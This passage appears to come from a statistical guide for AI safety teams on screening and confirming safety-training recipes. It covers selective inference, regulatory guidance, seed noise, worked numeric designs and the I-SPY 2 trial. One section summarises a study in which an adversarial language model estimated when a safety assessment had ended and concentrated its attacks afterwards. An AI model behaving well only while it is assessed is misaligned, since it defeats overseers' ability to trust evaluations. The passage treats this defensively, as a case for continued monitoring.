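0.0067 / 0.416 = 0.016

The numerator is the ordinary p-value for the pooled data. The denominator is the probability, given the rest of the data, that a useless recipe's pooled score would be high enough for it to be chosen. If the denominator is small, mostly lucky recipes would have been chosen, so the test requires stronger evidence.

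The test is much harder to pass when the runner-up scores close to the winner. If the runner-up had scored 1.9 instead of 1.2, the p-value would be 0.47. Even a confirmatory result of 4.0 standard errors, which is overwhelming on its own, would then give a p-value of 0.29. The formula holds fixed more of the data than the choice of winner depends on, which Gao and colleagues note can waste power. This version is a poor choice for a safety team whose leading recipes are nearly identical.

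*Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Freidling, Zhao and Gao, 2024) describes a version that doesn't assume normal data. Researchers simulate many random reassignments of the participants to treatments and keep only those that would have led to the same selection. The p-value is the share of the kept reassignments that give a result at least as strong as the observed one.

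### A comparison of the three tests

Gao and colleagues simulated a trial of five treatments and a control. Each group had 100 participants in the first stage. The best treatment then went to a second stage, with 100 new participants and 100 new controls. In the main scenario, one treatment improved the outcome by a quarter of a standard deviation, three had no effect and one was slightly harmful. They ran two million simulated trials and tested at a one-sided 5% level.

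| Result | Combination test | Selective test | Second stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-wide error when no treatment works | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trial-wide error when one works | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a useless treatment passes, once chosen | 9.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Chance that the harmful treatment passes, once chosen | 7.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Chance that the working treatment passes, once chosen | 67.6% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
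| Chance of choosing and confirming the working treatment | 60.3% | 63.3% | 48.9% |

The combination test keeps the trial-wide error rate at or below 5%, but a useless treatment that has been chosen passes almost twice as often as that. It had to beat a treatment that works to be chosen, so its first-stage result was probably very lucky. The test corrects only for choosing the best of five useless treatments, which is too small a correction here. The trial-wide rate stays low because the working treatment was chosen in 89% of trials, one of the three useless ones in 9% and the harmful one in 2%.

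When the two best treatments advanced to the second stage instead of only the best, the combination test's error rate was 6.8% in the rare trials where both were useless, and 4.7% where one was useless and the other worked. The other two tests' error rates stayed below 5%. When the working treatment advanced, it passed the combination test 58% of the time, the selective test 66% of the time, and the test using the second stage alone 44% of the time.

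Gao and colleagues don't claim that the selective test is always more powerful. It uses an exact rule for choosing the treatment, and different weights might improve the combination test. Matching its advantage over the second-stage-only test would also take fairly few extra participants. With about 154 participants per group in the second stage instead of 100, the second-stage-only test would have the same 71% power. That would add 108 participants to a trial of 800.

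### Which error rate matters

Gao and colleagues argue that the error rate among chosen treatments is often the more relevant one, because regulators decide on the chosen treatment, not on the trial as a whole. They present this as their own view and call for more debate.

The argument for the trial-wide rate is that rare failures have little effect on the total. Gao and colleagues give an example in which the error rate is 4% along a path that 99% of trials take and 50% along the other. The overall rate is 4.46%, which is acceptable to someone concerned with the number of errors over a long series of trials, but not to someone relying on a result from the second path. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2022) argues that the conceptual differences between conditional and unconditional approaches largely disappear when considering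 the whole set of hypotheses. Gao and colleagues, citing the journal version of that paper, accept that a well-built unconditional method can outperform a conditional one if the goal is inference about the whole set. Conditional methods can also become unstable after an unlikely selection.

Neither rate gives the probability that a confirmed treatment is useless. In the main scenario, about 1.6% of confirmed treatments were useless or harmful under the combination test, 0.8% under the selective test and 1.0% with the second stage alone. The three differed little in practice because useless treatments were seldom chosen. They would differ more in a pipeline where useless candidates often beat good ones.

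A safety team can avoid most of this dispute by testing on second-stage data alone, which controls both rates. The other two tests work only if the team can describe its screen mathematically. A combination test needs a valid first-stage p-value covering every candidate the team could have chosen, and no simple one exists when agents design hundreds of candidates in response to earlier scores. A selective test needs a selection rule exact enough to reapply to hypothetical data, which a team doesn't have if it chose by looking at the scores and discussing them. Neither method removes an error that both stages share, such as a judge that scores answers wrongly because of the recipe's style. New prompts usually cost little enough that a team can leave the screening data out of the final test, unless human experts have to grade the answers.

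### What drug regulators ask for

ICH's draft guideline E20 covers trials that choose a treatment partway through and analyse both stages together. It warns that the wrong analysis can more than double the type I error rate, for example when a company changes the sample size in response to early results and then uses an ordinary test. It expects companies to specify the possible changes, the rule for making them and the method of analysis before the trial starts. It also advises against making many complicated changes in a confirmatory trial or using an adaptive trial in place of proper early dose studies.

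The draft generally recommends methods that remain valid when the people monitoring a trial depart from the planned rule. For instance, they might need to choose the lower of two doses because the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A combination test remains valid if they do, but a selective test is no longer guaranteed to be valid unless the rule already covered that case.

Gao and colleagues find that neither E20 nor the US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials discusses the error rate among chosen treatments. The 2019 guidance refers to keeping the type I error rate "of the trial" at 2.5%, and E20 describes limiting false positive conclusions "within a trial".

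ICH endorsed the E20 draft for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September. In May 2026 the FDA's page for the draft still labelled it "Not for implementation". Existing regional guidance stays in force until a final version replaces it. ICH adopted an annex on good clinical practice at its June 2026 meeting, but E20 was not among the guidelines listed in Eglovitch's report *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026). *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, gives 17 and 18 November 2026 as the planned dates of the next meeting. Anyone relying on the draft should check whether it is now final.

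In *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026), drug industry groups praise the draft guideline overall but object that justifying an adaptive design under it would take more effort than justifying a conventional one.

### Correcting the measured effect

A useful graduate can still have an exaggerated screening score. ICH notes that the exaggeration persists even when the team chooses the winner on one outcome and measures its effect on a second outcome that the first is expected to predict. A safety team has the same problem if it ranks recipes with a quick benchmark and then quotes their screening gains on a related one.

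The earlier recipe lowered the attack success rate by 8 points in screening, with a standard error of 3.4. Suppose it graduated because it passed a cut-off of 5.8 points, and then lowered the rate by 5 points on new prompts, with a standard error of 1.9.

Shrinkage with the earlier sceptical prior lowers the screening estimate from 8 points to 4.6. The alternative is to condition on selection, which means finding the true gain at which recipes that pass the cut-off would average 8 points in screening. That gain is 4.2 points, because passing recipes with that true gain are overestimated by 3.8 points on average. Both methods can also use the new data.

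| Data used | Correction | Estimated gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | None | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Screen | Shrinkage | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Screen | Conditioning on selection | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| New prompts | None | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Both | None | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Both | Shrinkage | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Both | Conditioning on selection | 4.9 | 1.8 |

Once the team conditions on selection, adding the screening data reduces the standard error only from 1.9 points to 1.8. Conditioning can also give absurd estimates near the cut-off. A recipe that gained 6.5 points in the screen would get a corrected estimate of about −9 points from the screening data alone, compared with 3.8 points with shrinkage.

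Shrinkage is more stable, but it depends on the prior, and it underestimates the rare recipe that is much better than its predecessors. ICH expects the main estimate from a confirmatory trial to have little or no bias, so the result on new prompts is the natural choice for the main estimate. A team deciding how much to rely on the recipe can also report the shrunken estimate.

The new result stays unbiased only if the team reports it whether or not the recipe passes. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the pass mark is 3.7 points. If the true gain is 4.6 points, the measured gain among recipes that pass will average 5.6 points. A reader who sees only the successes will therefore still overestimate the gain, though by much less than if they relied on the screen.

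### What should be new in the confirmatory stage

Each kind of new evidence guards against a different error and supports a different claim. For example, confirming a recipe on fresh prompts does not show how it will work on a larger model.

| What is new | Error it guards against | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Luck with the screening prompts | This model does better on requests of the same kinds |
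| Training seeds | One lucky training run | The recipe works when someone trains with it again |
| Judge or human graders | A style that the screening judge misreads | The answers really are less harmful |
| Benchmark for the same failure | A gain tied to one benchmark's wording or format | The recipe reduces the failure more broadly |
| Open-ended audit | Failures that nobody wrote prompts for | A search of this size found no serious new problem |
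| Larger or newer model | An effect peculiar to the model used in screening | The recipe works on that model too |
| Production setting | Differences in system prompts, tools, conversation length and users | The intervention works in the product |

A training recipe needs at least the first three. The number of seeds matters more than teams may expect, because a few training runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. Suppose the recipe's true gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team divides about 1,060 new prompts equally among the trained models. If the team treats each model's gain as one observation and uses a t-test at the one-sided 2.5% level, the pass mark is typically about 11 points with three seeds, 6.5 with five and 4.8 with ten. For a claim about one particular model, the mark would be 3.7 points. A reliable estimate of seed noise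 from earlier recipes would lower the three-seed mark to about 5 points. If the control is also a trained model, the team has to retrain it with several seeds too.

A second benchmark is most useful if different people wrote it and it uses a different format. If it was built from the same templates, or its prompts came from the same language model, it may share the original's weaknesses. Even success on both benchmarks supports a claim about only those two, and a general claim about the failure requires several.

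In an open-ended audit, people or an AI system look for failures without following a fixed list of prompts. For a fair comparison, the team can set the budget and instructions in advance, audit the control the same way, and hide from the auditors which model is which. An audit is better for finding reasons to reject a graduate than for estimating the size of its benefit, because the auditors don't sample failures at random.

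On a larger model, the learning rate or amount of data may need to change. If the team tunes these settings on the larger model, the tuned recipe is a new candidate, and the team can't confirm it with the prompts used for tuning.

A team can begin production tests without risk to users by running the intervention on copies of real conversations and never showing anyone its answers. These tests measure needless refusals well but often measure safety gains poorly, because seriously harmful requests can be rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, a million conversations will contain only about 100, and at a failure rate of 30% the standard error of that rate is 4.6 percentage points. The team will usually have to combine production data on refusals and breakdowns with deliberate attacks on a copy of the full production system.

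#### Several claims from one test

Requiring a recipe to pass on new prompts, on a second benchmark and on a larger model reduces power, just as requiring it to pass several guardrails does. If each test has 90% power and the results are independent, a recipe that works in all three settings would pass all three tests only 73% of the time.

Alternatively, the team can list the claims from narrowest to broadest and test each at the full 2.5% level, stopping at the first failure. The chance of making any false claim stays at or below 2.5%, because the team can't make one without wrongly passing the first false claim on the list. If the recipe passes the test on new prompts but fails on the second benchmark, the team can still claim that it works on new prompts.

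The claims need separate data. *Conditional Inference for Secondary Outcomes Based on the Testing Result* (2025) points out that when researchers report a second result only after a favourable first one, the second result's error rate among the reported cases can be far above the nominal level. Suppose a recipe affects neither of two outcomes, and the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both measurements come from the same trained model. If the recipe passes the test on one outcome by chance, it will pass a nominal 2.5% test on the other about 18% of the time. With independent data for each claim, including new seeds, the rate would stay at 2.5%.

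### When the graduate is a bundle

Many graduates are bundles, such as a system prompt with an output filter, or safety data with a lower learning rate. I-SPY 2's first graduate was also a bundle, veliparib and carboplatin added to chemotherapy. Confirming a bundle shows that the combination works, but not that every part is necessary.

With two components, the team can compare four versions: the control, the prompt alone, the filter alone, and both. If each version has the same number of independent answers, the estimate of one component's average effect uses all four groups, and its variance is half that of a direct comparison between two versions. The interaction, which is how much the components help or hinder each other, has twice the standard error of a component's average effect, so estimating it with equal precision takes four times as many answers.

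Suppose the bundle lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 22%, and the prompt alone lowers it to 23%. The team may want to drop the filter because it slows every answer. It can test whether the attack success rate with the prompt alone is less than 2 percentage points above the bundle's. For 80% power, the earlier non-inferiority formula gives about 5,300 independent answers per version if the two are equally effective, and many more if the prompt alone is 1 point worse. If the filter adds little delay, the team may reasonably keep the bundle and claim a benefit only for the combination.

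If the bundle has more components, the team can test versions that each leave one out, which takes one extra version per component. This can miss redundancy because if two filters catch the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, even though removing both would.

### The plan to write beforehand

The team should write the confirmatory plan after choosing the graduate and before anyone sees a result on the new data. The plan should begin with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "Compared with the untrained model, recipe 17 lowers the rate of harmful answers to new single-message requests in our eight categories, averaged over ten new training seeds." It should also name the exact versions of the recipe, base model and judge.

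The screening gain is a poor basis for the sample size. For a true drop from 30% to 22%, about 630 independent answers per model give 90% power at a one-sided 2.5% level. If the true gain is the shrunken estimate of 4.6 points, the team needs about 1,980 answers per model for the same power. With only 630, power would be about 45%, so a useful recipe would fail confirmation more often than not. These figures don't account for seed noise or groups of similar prompts. The team can instead plan for the smallest gain that would make the intervention worthwhile.

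The pass rule covers the statistical test, the threshold and the guardrail margins. It also has to specify in advance how to count empty answers and errors by the judge, which failed training runs the team may restart, and whether the team will look at the results early. If the team tests several graduates, the plan also states the correction for multiple tests.

A failed test may be negative or inconclusive, and the plan should treat the two differently. If the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3 to 2 points, the team can rule out a 4.6-point benefit and drop the recipe. If it runs from −1.7 to 5.7, the team can rule out very little. It might then run one more test on a reserved batch of prompts, but only if the plan included that option from the start. Testing a useless recipe twice at the 2.5% significance level gives it a 4.9% chance of passing at least once, so each test should use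 a level of about 1.25% to keep the total near 2.5%.

ICH also recommends that only an independent committee and its statisticians see interim results by treatment group, because knowing them can subtly change how people run a trial. A safety team can follow the same principle by having someone outside the recipe's development hold the new prompts, run the test and grade the answers without knowing which model gave them. This is especially useful with human graders, who may be more generous to a recipe they expect to work.

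### Attackers who adapt after the test

A confirmatory test measures how well an intervention holds up against the attacks in that test. Once the intervention is in use, attackers can look for weaknesses and share what they find. A lower confidence limit for the gain on the tested attacks doesn't bound the failure rate against attacks invented later.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), Singh proves a limit for a particular kind of attacker, one who has access to a system's inputs during and after a safety assessment. The attacker does nothing until the system passes, so every result in the assessment looks exactly as it would without an attack. If nobody inspects the system or can withdraw approval afterwards, the expected number of extra failures is at least

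H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

H is the number of tasks after approval, v is the failure rate under attack, p is the normal failure rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that the assessment approves an unattacked system. With 1,000 tasks, failure rates of 50% and 2%, and a 95% chance of approval, this comes to 456 extra failures.

A stricter test doesn't remove this limit. In one of Singh's settings, where the normal failure rate was 45%, an assessment would need nearly 23,000 trials on average, rather than the 40 allocated, to distinguish that rate from 46%. Even then, the statistical guarantee would hold only for the period of the assessment, and it would be a mistake to extend it to later use.

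Singh also ran experiments with simulated robots and with AI agents doing banking tasks. After approval, commands in 34 of 36 robot episodes broke a limit on how close they could bring the robots to each other. In the banking tasks, attacks that began after approval caused an estimated 1.98 extra security violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). In another experiment, a language model with an adversarial goal estimated from noisy signals the probability that the assessment was over. Its estimate averaged 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards, and it concentrated its attacks after the assessment ended.

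Continued monitoring, with the power to withdraw approval, reduces the damage. Against an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and current reading, it cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. It also reduced completed tasks, because the system stops working when it loses approval. A team that adopts a confirmed intervention should therefore keep testing it against new attacks and decide in advance what failure rate would lead it to withdraw the intervention or restrict the system.

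## A complete design worked through in numbers

Suppose a team again has forty training recipes to test against a control, the original model, which has an attack success rate of 20%. Eight of the recipes lower the rate to 12% and the other 32 have no effect, but the team doesn't know this. The calculations treat all answers as independent, ignoring pairing and groups of similar prompts. At first, they also assume that retraining with the same recipe always gives an equally safe model.

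### The two stages

In the screen, each recipe answers 150 prompts and the control answers 2,000. For a useless recipe, the standard error of the measured drop is

√(0.2 × 0.8/150 + 0.2 × 0.8/2,000) = 3.4 points

To graduate, a recipe must pass a one-sided 10% test, which requires a drop of 1.28 standard errors, or 4.3 points. On average, 3.2 of the 32 useless recipes graduate. For a recipe that works, the standard error is 2.8 points, so its true drop of 8 points is 1.31 standard errors above the 4.3-point threshold. That gives it a 90% chance of graduating, and on average 7.2 of the eight working recipes graduate.

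The square-root rule would give the control only about 950 answers. The extra answers are mainly there to reduce the chance of several false positives occurring together, because they lower the correlation between recipes from 0.14 to 0.07.

In the confirmatory stage, each graduate answers 600 new prompts and the control answers another 2,000. The significance threshold is 0.5%, roughly a 5% error rate divided among ten graduates. The standard error for a useless recipe is now 1.9 points, and the pass mark is 4.8 points. A working recipe that has graduated passes 98% of the time.

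| Stage | Answers | Pass mark | Real recipes passing | Useless recipes passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8,000 | 4.3 points | 7.2 of 8 | 3.2 of 32 |
| Confirmation | about 8,260 | 4.8 points | 7.1 | 0.02 |

The design loses about one good recipe, nearly always in the screen. A 20% screening threshold would raise the number of good recipes confirmed from 7.1 to 7.6, but it would send 14 recipes to confirmation instead of 10 and use about 2,200 more answers. Wason, Jaki and Stallard (2013), in *Planning multi-arm screening studies within the context of a drug development program*, also found that lenient screens are efficient when the aim is to minimise the expected number of patients needed to confirm one successful drug. When every promising drug could go on to the confirmatory trial, the best threshold in their main scenario was 0.96 standard errors, or a one-sided error rate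 of about 17%.

### The same budget in one stage

The two stages use about 16,260 answers. A single-stage test with almost the same budget could give each recipe 306 prompts and the control 4,000. With a Bonferroni correction over 40 recipes at a one-sided 5% level, each recipe needs a p-value below 0.125%, which means an observed drop of at least 7.2 points. A recipe with a true drop of 8 points passes 66% of the time, so the team finds 5.3 of the eight on average, compared with 7.1 in the two-stage design.

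The single-stage test could also find 7.1 if the team lowered the pass mark to 5.7 points, but it would then pass about 0.27 useless recipes on average, about 17 times as many as the two-stage design. Two stages do better because the team stops testing most of the useless recipes after 150 prompts and then corrects for only about ten recipes instead of forty. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, show that correcting only for the survivors is valid if a useless candidate's screening result is independent of its final result. New prompts meet this condition here only because the example has no seed noise yet.

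Researchers in other fields report similar gains. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* compares designs for an experiment with 10,000 participants and three treatments, and finds that two stages had more power than one for all but the smallest effects. The best two-stage design used a third of the participants in the first stage and took one treatment forward to the second.

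An ordinary single-stage study can be too small to detect a modest improvement reliably. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents' safety under three prompt conditions, had about 252 answers per model in each condition. It reports 80% power only for differences of 10 to 13 points, which matches an uncorrected 5% test. With the study's Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons, the range would be roughly 14 to 17 points, so an 8-point improvement would usually go undetected.

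The two-stage design loses its advantage if most recipes work. If 32 of the 40 recipes were good, about 30 would graduate and the two stages would use 27,800 answers. The two-stage design would confirm 28.3 good recipes, while a single-stage test with the same budget and a Bonferroni correction would find 30.9. The screen would remove few recipes, and its 6,000 answers from recipes would not count towards the final result.

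Zocholl, Solveen and Schmid (2026) object to discarding the first-stage answers. In *A Novel Approach to the Design and Sample Size Planning*, they note that doing so in animal experiments raises the risk of missing a real effect, though they also call simple pooling of the two stages statistically flawed. With a proper correction for selection, pooling can help considerably when effects are small. In simulations where 5% of hypotheses were real, Zehetmayer and Posch (2012), in *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*, found 17% to 19% more small effects by pooling than by using the second stage alone. In the forty-recipe example, pooling could add at most about 0.2 good graduates on average, because the second stage already passes 98% of the good recipes that reach it.

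### Adding seed noise that the analysis ignores

Now suppose a recipe's true attack success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. A useless recipe will sometimes produce a model with a true rate of 17% or 23%. The control needs no training, so its true rate doesn't vary. The team keeps the same pass marks.

In the screen, the real standard deviation of a useless recipe's measured drop is √(3.4² + 3²) = 4.5 points. The pass mark of 4.3 points is now less than one standard deviation above zero, so 17% of useless recipes pass instead of 10%, which makes 5.4 useless graduates.

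The effect on the confirmatory test is much larger. Suppose the team retrains each graduate once with a fresh seed and tests the new model on 600 new prompts. The extra prompts reduce the sampling error to 1.9 points, but the seed noise is still 3 points, so the combined standard error is 3.5 points. The team thinks its pass mark is 2.6 standard errors above zero, but it is only 1.4. A useless graduate passes 8.7% of the time instead of 0.5%, and the test confirms about 0.5 useless recipes on average, roughly thirty times as many as planned. The number of good recipes confirmed falls from 7.1 to 5.4.

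Retesting the same trained models without retraining them would be worse. On average, the models behind the useless graduates really are about 3 points safer than the control, because the screen favoured lucky training runs. A useless graduate would therefore pass 27% of the time even on new prompts, and the team would confirm about 1.5 useless recipes along with 5.9 good ones. One confirmed recipe in five would be useless, although the models that passed would mostly be safer than the control. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning on harmless data changes safety, avoids this kind of error in its main claims. Its researchers had already seen the results from one seed, so they counted only two later seeds as confirmatory.

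The damage depends heavily on the size of the seed noise. This table assumes one fresh seed and the original pass marks.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Useless graduates | Useless recipes confirmed | Good recipes confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.2 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| 1 point | 3.5 | 0.04 | 6.8 |
| 2.1 points | 4.4 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 points | 5.4 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 4.4 points | 7.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

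All of these values are plausible. Attack success rates for the two safety-training methods in *DACE* had standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.6 points across three seeds on two benchmarks. Chang and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 2.1 points for the safety-training seed in their small models, where the seed changed only the order of the training examples.

The 4.4-point figure comes from a reasoning benchmark, not a safety one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training data and schedules. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions.

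### The repaired design

The team can fix most of the problem by training each graduate with five fresh seeds and testing each of the five models on 120 different prompts. The number of graded answers stays the same. The standard error for a useless recipe, including the seed noise, is

√(3²/5 + 1.9²) = 2.3 points

At the 0.5% level, the pass mark rises from 4.8 to 5.9 points. A good graduate now passes 84% of the time.

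| Confirmatory test, with 3 points of seed noise | Good recipes confirmed | Useless recipes confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, 600 new prompts | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| One fresh seed, 600 new prompts | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Five fresh seeds, old pass mark | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Five fresh seeds, corrected pass mark | 5.5 | 0.03 |

Correcting the pass mark without adding seeds would not be enough. With one seed, the mark would be 9.1 points, above the recipes' true effect, so a good graduate would pass only 37% of the time.

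The repair requires about 48 extra training runs, four for each of the 12 or so graduates. The team could raise the power further, to 92% by training ten seeds and testing each on 60 prompts, or to 94% by keeping five seeds and doubling the prompts. The better choice depends on whether training or grading takes fewer resources.

The screen's mark can stay at 4.3 points, even though its true error rate is 17%. Raising the mark to 5.8 points would restore the 10% rate and avoid about three confirmatory tests, but the design would end with an average of 0.7 fewer good recipes.

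#### If the seed noise is unknown

The 84% figure assumes that the team knows the standard deviation between seeds. If the team has to estimate it from the confirmatory runs, it can pool the spread between seeds across all 12 graduates. Each recipe's five seeds give four degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the spread), or 48 in total. The pass mark then rises to about 6.2 points and power falls to about 81%. If the team used only each recipe's own five seeds, power would drop to roughly half.

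Pooling assumes that all the recipes are about equally noisy. Basing the pass mark on a figure from earlier work is riskier, because small samples give poor estimates of spread. The 95% interval for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 27.7. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on speech models, says that the seed requirements it calculated from six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Those requirements also changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data. If the team assumed 3 points and the true figure were 4.4, the repaired test's error rate would be about 1.5% instead of 0.5%.

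These calculations also assume that seed noise is normally distributed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect theirs isn't, because two runs nearly agreed and the third collapsed. A safety recipe could fail similarly. If one of five models refused everything, its attack success rate would fall from 20% to zero, which would lower the recipe's average by 4 points even if the other four models hadn't improved. The team should therefore check each seed's score and apply the guardrails to every model.

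Tests that don't assume a normal distribution need more seeds. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which trained five seeds per method, points out that its exact sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.031, however large the effect. This test compares the observed result with the results from every combination of signs on the seeds' differences, and five differences have only 32 combinations. Passing at the 0.5% level would take at least eight seeds.

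### If only two recipes work, or none

The table shows how the design performs in less favourable cases, with the same 3 points of seed noise and the original screening mark.

| Recipes that work | Good graduates | Useless graduates | Good recipes confirmed, repaired design | Useless recipes confirmed, repaired design | Useless recipes confirmed, one seed and old mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
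| 2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

If two recipes are good, four of every five graduates are useless. The repaired test still keeps useless recipes to about 2% of those confirmed, compared with 29% for a test with one seed and the old mark.

If none of the interventions work, the repaired pipeline has about a 3% chance of confirming any of them, compared with over 40% for the version that ignores seed noise. It still uses 34 training runs and about 6,000 answers for confirmation.

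If the team confirms no recipes, it can rule out a pool with many good recipes, but not a pool with only one or two, or one with several whose effects are much smaller than 8 points. The chance of confirming none would be about one in 10,000 if eight recipes had an 8-point effect, and about 10% if two did.

### What to record at each step

*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) provides a standard checklist for reporting adaptive trials in medicine. According to *Development process of a consensus-driven CONSORT extension for randomised trials*, it adds seven items to the general checklist for randomised trials and modifies nine. One of these items covers the adaptive features planned in advance.

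Guidance for AI evaluations is newer. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), by an international network for AI measurement that includes the UK and the US, recommends keeping the full logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final, and recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. It treats preregistration as best practice and counts drafting the results report before testing starts as part of it. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, but this advice applies equally well to a safety screen.

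*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, requires a confidence interval for every main result. It also warns that a commercial model can change while its name stays the same, so the team should record dates as well as version names.

The checklist below applies this advice to the forty-recipe pipeline.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before screening | Every recipe's code, data and settings; the base model and judge versions; the source and grouping of the prompts; the guardrail margins; the screening threshold; the assumed seed noise and where the figure comes from; the simulated error rates, including the case where nothing works |
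| During screening | Every score, including failed runs and repeats; the seed, date and purpose of each run; all answers and the judge's verdicts; the control's score in each round; any change to a recipe, prompt or judge |
| At graduation | The number of recipes tested; each recipe's measured gain and standard error; which recipes passed and why; any exception to the rule and who approved it |
| Before confirmation | The exact claim; the new seeds and prompts, and proof that nobody used them earlier; the pass mark and how it accounts for seeds; the correction for several graduates; the rules for crashed runs, unusable answers and early looks |
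| After confirmation | Every graduate's result, including failures; each seed's score on the main measure and the guardrails; the gain on new data with its interval; the human check of the judge; every departure from the plan |
| After adoption | The model and system in which the team uses the recipe; the results of later attacks; the failure rate that would lead the team to withdraw it |

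## How graduates of medical platform trials fared

I-SPY 2 screened drugs for early breast cancer from 2010 to 2022. Several of its results are public, and two of the drugs it graduated later went through large phase 3 trials, so it offers a rare chance to compare a graduation rule's predictions with phase 3 outcomes.

### How I-SPY 2 chose its graduates

Patients had tumours with a high risk of coming back, and they took drugs for several months before surgery. The control group received standard chemotherapy, and most experimental arms added one or two drugs to it. The outcome measured was complete response, meaning pathologists found no cancer left in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery.

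The researchers divided the tumours into eight subtypes by whether they had hormone receptors, whether they had the growth receptor HER2, and whether they scored above a cut-off on MammaPrint, a 70-gene test. They then judged each drug in up to ten "signatures", groups of subtypes that a company might want to treat, such as all HER2-positive tumours.

In the trial Rugo and colleagues describe, one patient in five went to the control group, and the others were more likely to receive drugs that were doing well in patients with their subtype. A drug graduated if, in at least one of ten signatures, it had an 85% predicted chance of success in a future 300-patient trial with the same control and the same outcome. It left the trial if that chance fell below 10% in all ten. No arm could have more than 120 patients.

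The hypothetical trial is deliberately small. With 150 patients in each group and a 26% response rate in the control group, a drug that truly adds 20 percentage points to the response rate would succeed in the trial about 95% of the time. A drug that adds 10 points would succeed less than half the time, so it couldn't graduate even if everyone knew its effect exactly.

Adaptive allocation makes the raw response rates misleading. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) reports that 37% of patients on neratinib, a drug that blocks HER2, had a complete response across all subtypes, compared with 20% of controls. But the algorithm had assigned neratinib more often to the patients most likely to benefit. With the same mix of subtypes as the control group, the neratinib rate would have been about 27%, so only about 7 of the 17 percentage points came from the drug. The trial's analysis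 avoids this error by comparing drugs within subtypes.

I-SPY 2 also reused control patients who had enrolled before a drug entered the trial. The model adjusted their results for trends over time and gave them less weight than controls who enrolled while the drug was being tested. The comparison between drug and control therefore depends on the accuracy of that adjustment. Berry, who designed the trial, says the combined pool of controls was typically about ten times as large as an experimental arm.

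### What counted as a false positive

A drug can graduate in a signature even if it helps only some of the subtypes in it. Berry counted a graduation as a false positive only if nobody in the signature would benefit. Suppose a drug adds 40 points in one subtype, which makes up half of a signature, and does nothing in the other half. If the drug graduates in the whole signature and is then given to all of those patients, half of them gain nothing, but Berry's definition would not count this as a false positive.

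This definition suits a search for any sign of activity, but it is too lenient for a claim about everyone in the group. A safety recipe that reduces a model's help with cyberattacks but has no effect on seven other categories of harm would also count as a true graduate.

Berry says that designers should work out a Bayesian trial's error rates by simulation, but a rough calculation can indicate how strict the 85% rule was. In the signature where the drugs veliparib and carboplatin graduated, the data carried about as much information as 46 treated patients and 25 controls. The earlier formula for predictive probability, with a flat prior, gives 87% for the observed result, close to the 88% that Rugo and colleagues report. A drug with that much data needed a measured gain of about 24 percentage points to reach 85%. A useless drug would show a gain at least that large roughly 2% of the time.

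That figure is for one signature and one look. If a drug had ten independent chances of 2% each, the total would be 18%. The signatures overlap, which lowers the total, but the trial recalculated its predictions every month, which raises it.

### Nine graduates from 23 drugs

Eighteen companies supplied 23 experimental treatments to I-SPY 2, according to Berry. Nine graduated. Under the trial's rules, an arm that didn't graduate stopped because its predicted chance of success was too low or it had reached its maximum size. Four of the nine graduates have since received marketing approval for some form of early breast cancer. I-SPY 2 ended in 2022, and a differently designed trial, I-SPY 2.2, replaced it.

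#### Neratinib

I-SPY 2 tested neratinib as a replacement for trastuzumab, then the standard HER2 drug. Neratinib graduated for HER2-positive, hormone-receptor-negative tumours. In *Adaptive Randomization of Neratinib in Early Breast Cancer*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2016) estimate a complete response rate of 56% on neratinib and 33% on trastuzumab. The 95% intervals were wide (37% to 73% and 11% to 54%), partly because the control group included only 22 patients with HER2-positive tumours.

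Neratinib passed the 85% threshold while some of its patients were still waiting for surgery, so the model predicted their outcomes from MRI scans. When all the results were in, the predicted chance of success had dropped to 79%, a small example of the winner's curse. Park and colleagues say the designers expected such drops and set the threshold high for that reason.

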